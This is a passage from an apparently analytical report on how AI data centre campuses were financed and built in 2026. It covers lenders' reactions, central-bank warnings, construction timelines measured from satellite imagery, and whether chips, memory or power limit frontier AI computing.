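Investors have started to price in this risk. In late October the cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX against default rose to levels more typical of junk-rated borrowers, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities did not predict a credit crunch, but it warned clients that even technology giants could be affected because they back so many projects with their own balance sheets.

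### How lenders reacted in late 2026

By the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Of this, $1.3 trillion was for leases that had not yet begun and $1.9 trillion was for other orders, some of them unrelated to data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow, and Oracle did not expect its own to turn positive again before 2028.

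The Nasdaq 100 index then lost $2.5 trillion in value on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Share prices partly recovered, then fell again later in the month. Xinhua reported another drop on 4 December, which left the broader Nasdaq Composite slightly below its level after the 5 November fall.

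Within days of that fall, some banks told Reuters' sources that they were reluctant to finance more AI deals, including ones supported by Google or Anthropic, partly because they already held so much AI debt.

The spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a benchmark such as US government debt. On 5 November it averaged 1.48 percentage points on investment-grade AI bonds and 0.77 on the rest of the market, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). If investors expected to lose 60% of their money in a default and wanted the spread only to cover those losses, 1.48 points would imply a default risk of 2.5% a year. The true risk is probably much lower, because borrowers such as Microsoft and Meta are very profitable and the volume of new bonds has also pushed up rates.

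Weaker borrowers have had a harder time raising money. Besides Lambda's Kansas City bonds and OpenAI's chip deal with Broadcom, lenders have cut or repriced at least five financings since August. Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting on one of them, and Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) covers the most recent. Reuters and 董 cover the other three.

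| Borrower | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zenith Arc | Data centre for the trading firm Jane Street | Sold bonds at 99.5 cents on the dollar in August, and their yield then rose |
| CleanSpark | $2.3 billion for a Meta data centre | Sold bonds at 98.5 cents with 7.875% interest and a promise to repay in instalments |
| Nebius | General funding | Dropped a planned high-yield bond in October and took a $3.5 billion secured bank loan |
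| QTS | Data centres | Cut a sale from about $800 million to $300 million rather than pay a higher rate |
| CoreWeave | $4.3 billion for chips to serve Meta | Offered 3.25 points over a benchmark, against 2.25 for a similar loan in March |

In all five cases lenders charged more or lent less, but no borrower defaulted. The CleanSpark deal is the most worrying for developers, because it needed a discount even with a financially strong tenant. The CoreWeave deal is more reassuring, because the banks expect the loan to receive an investment-grade rating on the strength of Meta's payments, even though CoreWeave's own bonds due in 2032 recently traded below 75 cents on the dollar. An extra percentage point of interest on a $26 billion chip loan costs at most $260 million a year, about 3% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt. A developer with a good contract can absorb that, but one whose project was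 expected to return 12% can't afford to borrow at close to 12%.

### What regulators have warned about

Central banks worry mainly about how losses could spread, because much of the debt is held by lenders that are hard to observe. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, supplied 34% of AI investment finance in 2025, up from 9% a year earlier, according to an OECD estimate cited by the Bank of England. Bank of America analysts expect almost all of next year's growth in AI borrowing to come from private credit, MarketWatch reports.

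Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described the special purpose vehicles behind many campuses as "shadow borrowing" in BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Private credit funds and insurers hold the vehicles' debt, which stays mostly off the hyperscalers' balance sheets, and banks provide credit lines to the vehicles. The economists identified three ways in which trouble could spread:

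- a vehicle has to refinance its debt and can't find lenders;
- private credit funds pull back when conditions worsen;
- a guarantee falls due and the hyperscaler suddenly has to pay.

Banks are exposed even when they did not make the original loan. Shaping Tomorrow cites an estimate by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, that banks have about $220 billion of direct exposure to private credit, a market of $1.5 to 2 trillion.

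In July the Bank of England modelled a crash in which US shares fell 45% over six quarters and corporate spreads rose by 3.5 points. UK output ended up 2.2 percentage points lower, but British banks had already withstood stress tests with shocks at least as severe.

By 26 November the Bank of England's tone was more urgent. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that stress in one market was more likely to spread to others. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the bank put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. That total includes leases and purchase orders, which bring buildings and equipment in return, and guarantees that may never fall due, so it is not an estimate of possible losses. The bank also found that the autumn's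 market falls had spread little and that the UK financial system had coped.

### The case that the debt is sound

Optimists argue that demand for computing exceeds supply, so a lender that repossesses chips or a building can quickly find another user. The rise in H100 rental prices supports this view. Nick Robbins, an executive at CoreWeave, also said that Nvidia's much older V100 and A100 chips still earn strong returns. He was speaking on a panel that The Information published as sponsored content, and he has an interest in making this claim because CoreWeave borrows against such chips.

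Revenue has also exceeded forecasts. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, writes that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic's July figure and OpenAI's November figure already add up to $115 billion.

Energised sites are scarcer still, and the political backlash could make them more so. If states restrict new data centres, finished ones would become more valuable, which would better protect their lenders. Lenders to unfinished sites would be worse off, because a moratorium could stop construction of the data centre that secures their loan.

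The argument is convincing when one tenant fails for reasons specific to that company. If Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI, for example, OpenAI would probably want Anthropic's computers. The argument is much weaker if demand falls across the industry, because many lenders would then be selling similar chips to few buyers, and the 40% column of the table could be too mild.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

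| Evidence | If the debt is sound | If large losses are coming | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price of older chips | Holds up as Vera Rubin chips arrive | Falls by well over 18% a year | Rising for the H100 |
| AI developers' revenue | Grows faster than their rent and chip payments | Stalls as new leases begin | Anthropic up sevenfold in the seven months to July; OpenAI flat for two months |
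| Spreads on debt without a guarantee | Narrow as borrowers make their payments | Widen even when few new bonds are on sale | Wider, with record supply |
| Rent after a tenant defaults | Close to the old rent | Far lower, or the building stays empty | No large case yet |

The rental price of older chips is the most useful of these, because it reflects demand from every user and determines what a lender could recover. In the five-year example, the chips' value can fall by at most about 18% a year and still cover the debt at the end of every year. Spreads are harder to interpret because they also rise when hyperscalers sell a lot of bonds.

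The debt for the chips in Broadcom's October deal would be most at risk around 2029, because the chips start arriving in 2027 and, in the 40% case, the lender's shortfall is largest two years into the loan. On-time payments in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the debt is safe.

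## How long construction takes and what delays it

Builders have typically taken two to two and a half years to go from clearing the land to 1 GW of facility power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Published schedules tend to be shorter. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach a gigawatt by July 2026, but only two did, both later than forecast.

### The order of work

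Each building on a campus goes through roughly the same stages, and a large campus has buildings at several stages at once.

| Stage | What happens | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Crews strip and level the land | Land and permits |
| Foundations | They bury pipes and cables and pour concrete | Level ground |
| Shell | They put up the steel frame, roof and walls | Foundations |
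| Substation | They install transformers, which lower the voltage of the grid supply | Level ground and delivered equipment |
| Cooling | They set chillers or cooling towers outside the building | Foundations for the equipment |
| Electrical fit-out | Electricians install cables, switchgear and batteries indoors | A watertight roof |
| Racks | Technicians connect the servers to power, coolant and the network | Working power and cooling, and clean halls |
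| Testing | Engineers run each system alone, then all of them at full load | Each system as it is finished |

The shell, substation and outdoor cooling units occupy separate parts of the site, so different crews can build them at the same time. According to Cleanview's dates for Abilene, Crusoe finished the first shell in December 2024, the same month it began clearing land for gas turbines, and applied for the turbines' air permit a month later. The first 200 MW was running by September 2025, four months before the gas plant was complete, because the site already had a small substation.

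The critical path is the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Its length is the shortest time the project can take. A delay on the path delays the opening by the same amount, while other tasks can run somewhat late without delaying it.

Construction would take 14 months if clearing, foundations, the shell and the fit-out took three months each, and racks and final testing together took two. Two OpenAI sites in Texas have moved at close to that pace. At Milam County, clearing began in September 2025, foundations in January and roofing by late March. At Shackelford County, roofing followed clearing by about eight months, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

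If the transformers take 30 months to arrive and the developer orders them a year before clearing begins, they arrive in month 18. Installation takes three months, so the substation starts up in month 21. Racks and testing take another two months, and the site opens in month 23, nine months late. Hiring more roofers would not shorten the delay. Ordering the transformers nine months earlier, or having gas turbines ready by month 12, would prevent it entirely.

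Meta put up buildings at Prometheus, its campus in Ohio, faster than it could power them. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* describes the tents that house some of the servers as aluminium structures under weatherproof fabric, which go up faster than an ordinary shell. By the end of August 2026, twelve tents in the north of the campus looked finished, but the gas plants meant to power them weren't running. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* expected six of the tents to start operating by the end of November. It conservatively estimates that the other six will start in July 2028, when another plant is due.

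Microsoft had a similar wait in San Antonio, Texas, where a finished building apparently stood idle until its substation was complete, according to a copy of Epoch AI's notes published by Globaia (2026). At Abilene, once the roofs and the 1 GW substation were finished, the completion date depended on work inside the buildings.

### How outsiders measure progress

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment in satellite images and estimates the capacity of each unit from the number and diameter of its fans and the space it covers. It derived these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The power available to the computers is then:

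IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power, as before.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling with its model. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.2 and an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the building would have 191 MW of IT power and 230 MW of facility power.

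Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how fast the owner runs the fans. In practice, where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as a chip count, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same cases.

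Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for a single building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It now estimates 369 MW of IT power for that building. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Comparing several sources catches some of these errors. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The range for all eight buildings is 1.1 to 1.5 GW, so the finished campus exceeds a gigawatt by every estimate.

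Dates are harder to establish than size, because a building can look finished for months before its computers run. Epoch AI counts construction from the first visible clearing of land. It assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power is still missing. Other clues narrow the date. In August 2026, infrared drone video of Prometheus showed heat from the roof vents of four tents in a group of six, while about 69% of the neighbouring power plant's turbine capacity was running. At an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, China, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers, which suggested they were off.

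### How long the largest sites took

The table uses Epoch AI's dates and counts 1 GW as facility power, converted from IT power at Epoch AI's default ratios.

| Site | Clearing began | Months to first operation | Months to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 | At most 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 | 29 (estimated) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | 30 | Not reached |
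| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 | Not reached |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | 42 | Not reached |

Epoch AI reported in November 2025 that builders took 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, but no site it tracked had yet done so, and the range rested partly on projections. The one-year figure was xAI's own target for Colossus 2, which took up to four months longer. Meta's Prometheus has not reached a gigawatt after more than four and a half years, but Meta probably cleared its first plot there for an ordinary data centre, so the build time is weak evidence of how long a campus designed for AI from the start would take.

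The choice of starting date can roughly halve a reported build time. DataCenterNews reported that Amazon began work at New Carlisle in September 2024 and had seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI saw land being cleared there in February 2024 and counts the same seven buildings as operational in June 2025, 16 months later. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, from Cleanview, gives 12 months for the first two buildings at Abilene, counting from when Crusoe began putting up the structures in September 2024. Counting from when the land was cleared adds almost four months, and Epoch AI thinks the second building wasn't fully running until December 2025.

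#### The 122 days of Colossus

Nvidia announced that it and xAI had built the first Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a similar build time of 131 days, from the start of work on 24 April 2024 to the full 100,000 chips on 2 September.

The figure excludes the time it took to build the structure itself, a closed appliance factory. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, an article in an infrastructure newsletter, dates the purchase of the site to December 2023, so about nine months passed between buying the building and running all the chips in it. xAI could also get chips more easily than most buyers, because it took some that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, according to Fortune (2024).

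It also leaves out much of the work on power. The factory had an 8 MW supply. According to the newsletter, xAI built a 150 MW substation itself in 97 days for $24 million. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, approved the full 150 MW only in November 2024, and xAI relied on gas turbines until then. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the 139 MW of computers needed about 195 MW, which is more than the approved supply.

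Those 195 MW are about a fifth of a gigawatt. Colossus 1 took 15 months to reach its present 340 MW of IT power, which is still under half a gigawatt of facility power. The 122 days are therefore a better estimate of how fast a rich buyer can fill an existing building than of how long it takes to build a gigawatt campus on bare land.

xAI repeated the method at Colossus 2. Cleanview records that it used a building of about 1 million square feet from 2023 and a former power plant site that still had high-voltage lines. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that xAI took six months to reach 200 MW, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months for comparable clusters. In the 14-month example above, clearing, foundations and the shell take nine months, so the existing building could explain the whole difference.

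### The November 2025 forecast

In November 2025 Epoch AI named the month in which each of five sites would probably reach 1 GW of facility power. Its site pages now list IT power, so the table converts those figures to facility power. The conversion uses the same default ratios except at Abilene, where the ratio is 1.43, based on 147 MW of facility power for each 103 MW of IT power.

| Site | Forecast (2026) | Ratio | Facility power since | Delay after the forecast month |
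|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 1.2 | 751 MW in December 2025, 1,092 MW by 23 March | Up to two months |
| Colossus 2 | February | 1.4 | 686 MW on 6 April, 1,324 MW by 15 June | One to four months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March, "borderline" | 1.2 | 763 MW since June | Not reached, and no growth projected |
| Prometheus | May | 1.2 | About 811 MW at the end of November | Not reached |
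| Abilene | July | 1.43 | 882 MW on 10 September, about 1,176 MW on 1 November | About three months |

None of the five was on time. Three had reached a gigawatt by early November, though Abilene's date is only an estimate. These results don't change if we use a ratio of 1.3 for every site, which Epoch AI gave as typical when it made the forecast.

Fairwater Atlanta's size was probably misjudged, more than its construction delayed. Epoch AI attributes 636 MW of IT power to Microsoft there and expects no more, which would be under 0.9 GW of facility power even at a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4. Prometheus has the longest delay. Epoch AI's current schedule has it reaching a gigawatt in January 2027 at a ratio of 1.4, or in July 2027 at 1.2, which is 8 or 14 months late respectively.

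Part of the error may come from the 150-day rule, which assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. At New Carlisle, one building took about 180 days and another about 230. One building at Abilene took about 240 days. The operating dates are estimates, but if seven months is more typical than five, forecasts based on roof completion will be about two months early.

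A later forecast was also too optimistic. In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle's next two buildings to be running by 21 June, but they were not running until October. A few weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had counted four buildings in operation at Abilene. Five days after that report, Oracle said that 200 MW was running, which is equivalent to two buildings.

Readers can also mistake estimates like these for confirmed results. In early 2026, Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* said Epoch AI's analysts had found that xAI had passed a gigawatt. Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 2 now shows the site well below a gigawatt until at least April.

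### Transformers, switchgear, chillers and electricians

Large transformers have some of the longest waits of any equipment on a site. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks in mid-2025, or about two and a half years, and at 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Builders have typically taken no longer than that to clear a site and reach a full gigawatt, so a developer that orders transformers only when clearing starts is likely to still be waiting for them when the first buildings are ready.

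In 2025, large chillers and switchgear (the switches and breakers that direct power and cut it off after a fault) typically arrived several months to a year and a half after they were ordered, depending on the size and the maker. These waits may have changed since.

A well-funded buyer can get cooling equipment quickly. xAI had 121 chillers in place at Colossus 2 just over six months after clearing began. At Abilene, four of the eight buildings had few or no chillers in mid-January 2026, when the big substation was almost finished. The images can't show whether the chillers were late or Crusoe had planned to install them in that order.

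Developers can reserve equipment years ahead, but electricians are harder to secure because an apprenticeship takes four or five years. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. If half of the roughly 3,000 people working at the Abilene campus in July 2025 were electricians, 20 such campuses would need 30,000, or about 4% of the national total. Hiring them could still be hard because many campuses are in thinly populated counties and few electricians have worked on high-voltage equipment.

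In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade group, 45% of construction firms said that labour shortages had delayed their projects. The survey covered all kinds of construction, and contractors have an interest in stressing shortages when they lobby for training money and work visas. The survey is better evidence that delays are common than of how long they last.

### Delays at other sites

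Several smaller projects also missed their dates. The developer Khazna said in October 2024 that its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Core Scientific planned to have a rebuilt site in Dalton, Georgia, ready for CoreWeave in the first half of 2025. The building still had no cooling units at the end of August, and the company announced its completion around October.

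Owners also change their plans partway through. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025 and later replaced the design with a nine-building one, which Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* forecasts for May 2028. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then moved the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over a 900 MW project next door.

These examples can't show how often projects are late, because outsiders are more likely to notice and write about missed dates than met ones. The five-site forecast is a fairer test because Epoch AI named the sites before it knew the results, but five is a small sample.

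In April Epoch AI projected that five of the other Stargate sites would be complete in the last quarter of 2028. It based that date more on typical build times than on knowledge of each site. Land clearing at the five sites began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so the projection allows about three years for each. That is longer than Abilene needed, but several of the sites depend on new gas plants, which could also be late.

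### Secrecy and outside monitoring

Outsiders can locate a gigawatt campus even when the company doesn't announce its address. Microsoft didn't give the location of its Fairwater site near Atlanta when it unveiled the site, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) traced it through public records to a 615-acre campus built by QTS. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by looking for cleared land and comparing roof shapes with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

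Outsiders can also use images to check developers' claims about progress. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures at Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the announcement was optimistic or timed to make the project look ahead of schedule, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

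The same method could help enforce an international agreement on AI. A limit on the size of data centres would be the easiest to check, because a gigawatt campus takes more than a year to build and free satellite images with ten-metre pixels can show the cleared land. Small sites and computers in existing buildings would be harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%.

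Satellite images don't show which chips a data centre contains or how their owner uses them. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a 45% cut in the estimated computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, after Epoch AI changed its view of which chips were inside. The estimate of the campus's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. An agreement that limited computing capacity or banned certain training runs would therefore need inspections or records from the sites as well as images.

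## Whether sites and power are what limits frontier AI

By Epoch AI's estimate, an AI chip takes about 16 weeks from the start of silicon production to shipping, while a gigawatt campus takes two years or more to build. This gap is the main reason people believe that sites and power, rather than chips or money, now limit frontier AI. That belief is much more accurate for some companies and years than for others.

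### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input of which a little more would add the most usable computing now. Usable computing means working chips in a powered building, so the scarcest input sets the amount:

usable computing = the smallest of (chips delivered, energised IT power × computing per megawatt, budget ÷ cost per unit of computing)

Suppose a developer has chips equivalent to 500,000 H100s and 300 MW of energised IT power. At Abilene's 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that power can run 372,000 of them. Power is the bottleneck, because 1% more power would bring another 3,720 into use, while 1% more chips would bring none. If the developer energises another 150 MW, it will have enough power for 558,000, which is more than it has, so chips will become the bottleneck.

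A component with a long lead time isn't necessarily a bottleneck. Electrical transformers take more than two years to arrive, but a developer that ordered enough of them three years ago isn't short of them today.

What limits frontier AI also depends on the time frame. Most of what a company orders today won't be running this year, so this year's limit is whatever the industry ordered too little of between 2023 and 2025. Over five years, suppliers can build new chip factories and turbine plants, so the limit depends on how much they are willing to risk. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that chip makers and turbine makers both hesitate to expand for a boom that may not last.

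A limit on one company also differs from a limit on the industry. In the year to late 2025, Amazon added 3.8 GW of data centre capacity, Microsoft 2 GW and xAI about 1 GW, according to Latitude Media. A company that falls behind can outbid its rivals or rent from them, but the industry as a whole has nobody to rent from.

### The argument that sites and power are the limit

The argument has four premises:

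1. Frontier AI needs computing that grows several-fold every year.
2. Developers can get the chips and the money.
3. Energised sites take longer to arrive than chips.
4. Nothing can take the place of a new energised site.

The conclusion depends on all four. A developer that can't get chips would gain nothing from another site, and a developer that can find computing elsewhere doesn't need another site.

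### How fast computing has to grow

The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four to six times), according to Epoch AI. Developers' total capacity has grown almost as fast. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Reaching 12 GW would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year.

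Builders have kept up by rapidly increasing the size of the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, computing capacity at the largest site at any given time has doubled every seven months and IT power every ten, equivalent to growing 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity per megawatt at these sites has therefore improved by about 40% a year. The trends rest on only ten data points for computing and six for power.

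In June 2026 Epoch AI predicted that no site would have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. So far this pause hasn't put the industry behind the trend. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and the trend for the largest site reaches about 1.45 million in late November 2026. If Colossus 2 reaches the 1,531 MW of IT power projected for February 2027 with a similar mix of chips, it will have about 1.8 million, still close to the trend.

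The shortfall would come later in 2027. The next projected record is Google's Goodnight campus in October, with 2 million H100-equivalents, about half of what the trend implies. Epoch AI expects a return to trend soon afterwards, with 3.5 million at a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion by January 2028. These would still be 70 to 77% of the trend's central value, and Cedar Rapids may already be late. Epoch AI had projected 990,000 H100-equivalents there by mid-November 2026, which would have made it the third-largest site by computing capacity, but it isn't among the five largest.

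Growth in power looks slower still. The three sites that Epoch AI projects will set power records in 2028 would have about half the power that the trend implies. In a line fitted to past and projected records, growth slows at the present to 1.5 times a year, which means power doubles every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, partly because a project that is unknown or finishes faster than expected could change the result. But a site that opens in early 2028 would normally be under construction by now, so there is limited room for surprises.

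A developer can also build several campuses at once, so its total capacity can keep growing even if its largest site does not. The premise therefore accurately describes what developers are buying, but it is weaker as a claim about what they need, because they can train new models on a fixed amount of computing, though with slower gains.

### Chips and memory

Three components that AI chips need have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The logic die does the calculations, high-bandwidth memory feeds it data, and advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. Most leading chips use a packaging process called CoWoS from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips.

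In 2025 the main limits on frontier AI were chip packaging and memory. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of each but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, so they could have obtained more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI.

TSMC has since expanded packaging quickly, though the pace is slowing. The table's figures up to 2025 are from Epoch AI. The 2026 and 2028 figures are from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a Taiwanese report. The 2027 figure is market talk reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

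| Year | Packaging capacity (wafers a month) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | About 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | About 1.9 times |
| 2026 | About 130,000 | About 1.9 times |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | About 1.5 times |
| 2028 | 260,000 | About 1.3 times |

Each wafer also carries more computing as chips improve. If computing per wafer rises 40% a year, as computing per megawatt does, the supply of new AI computing would grow a little over 2 times in 2027, compared with 2.7 times in 2025. Based on the packaging figures, that seems to be the upper limit unless other companies' packaging plants take on some of the work.

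Logic dies have since become scarce too. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages in TSMC's two newest manufacturing processes, 3nm and 2nm, as well as in packaging. AI chips are moving to 3nm, where they compete with Apple's for capacity. Packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

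Memory supply is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. Higher memory prices or more memory per chip could explain the rise. Heim said in spring 2026 that there wasn't enough memory and that manufacturers lacked the factory space to make more.

The best evidence that chips are the limit comes from TSMC's earnings call on 15 October 2026. Investors worried that customers would run out of power or money, and TSMC replied that it had already allowed for both. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reported that the company had reviewed its customers' data centre construction, finances and power supply and had sent a team to the US to check. TSMC concluded that demand still exceeded what it could make and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

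TSMC had a motive to reassure investors, since Asian chip shares were falling that day. Customers who fear a shortage may also order more chips than they need, much as developers file duplicate requests for grid connections. But TSMC is investing $60 to 64 billion this year and has nearly 25 projects under way, according to a Chinese transcript of the call. It would be unlikely to spend that much if it thought its customers lacked the sites and power to use its chips.

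The premise that developers can get chips is therefore true for a rich buyer that ordered early, but not for the industry as a whole. The premise that they can raise enough money is better supported. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's deals suggests that a fast-growing developer with a supplier's backing can still borrow enough.

### Signs that energised sites are scarce

A site with power takes longer to get than an order of chips, but once the chip factories are full, extra chips need a new factory. The additional plant that TSMC announced in October for one of its newest processes should start mass production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement, which is not much faster than a campus.

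If power were the tighter limit, chips would pile up waiting for buildings. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running. The gap of 4 million comes from Epoch AI's assumption that chips take three months to install. If they took six months, only 12 million would have been running. A growing wait would be better evidence of a pile-up, but at CoreWeave the wait got shorter. The company said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to start earning money, and by late 2025 it took weeks.

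Lack of power has held up some individual buildings, including Meta's tents at Prometheus and a Microsoft building in San Antonio. These delays don't necessarily mean that chips sat idle, because the owners could have sent the chips to other buildings.

Usage limits are a sign of scarce computing, but they don't reveal which input is short. In late March 2026 some of Anthropic's heaviest users used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and the company stopped some outside tools from drawing on its subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as use of its coding assistant surged. Three things could explain limits like these:

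- **Forecasting.** Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that developers have to buy capacity before they know the demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it couldn't have ordered for that growth two years earlier.
- **Pricing.** Heim thinks developers would currently rather ration than raise prices. A higher price would have removed the queue without adding a single chip.
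- **Research.** Heim cites reports that around 60% of developers' computing goes to research and development. A developer could move some of it to its users, at the cost of slower progress on new models.

Hut 8's tenant pays 40% more than Applied Digital's, and a turbine slot was resold for up to 46% extra. These prices suggest that some buyers will pay much more to get power sooner.

Yet the price of computing has risen faster than the price of buildings. The rental price of an H100 was up about 41% by late November, while Applied Digital's newest lease costs about 14% more than its leases from the previous year. If only buildings were in short supply, landlords should have been able to claim most of the increase. But the two prices are for different dates, because an H100 rental buys computing today and a new lease buys a building in 2027 or 2028. Together they suggest that ready-to-use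 computing is very scarce now and that the market expects buildings to be only moderately scarce in two years.

### What can take the place of a new site

#### More efficient chips

A data centre owner with a fixed power supply can add computing by replacing older chips. Abilene's Nvidia Blackwell chips need about 0.8 kW to match an H100 that draws 1.4 kW, so replacing H100s would raise a site's computing by about 70% without any new power. At today's prices, the replacement would cost about $26 billion per gigawatt. It also requires new chips, so it helps only when power is scarcer than chips.

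#### Computing that others own

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together probably used less than half of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI tentatively estimates OpenAI's share at 10 to 15%. Much of the computing outside these frontier developers runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open models and AI for images, biology and robotics.

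| Developer | Computing at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Unclear, but probably less than OpenAI |

A frontier developer can expand its computing without a new site by taking over capacity from another company. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. The deal did not increase the world's computing capacity, but Colossus 1 alone equalled up to 30% of what Anthropic had a few months earlier. Partly as a result, Anthropic's spending on computing was set to double in one quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

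Anthropic probably paid a high price for speed. At the rate Microsoft pays Nebius, $15 billion a year would rent about 1,290 MW of IT power. That is as much as Colossus 1 and all of Colossus 2 had running in mid-June, and Anthropic got only part of Colossus 2.

This source of growth will run out. Epoch AI imagines that Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is then:

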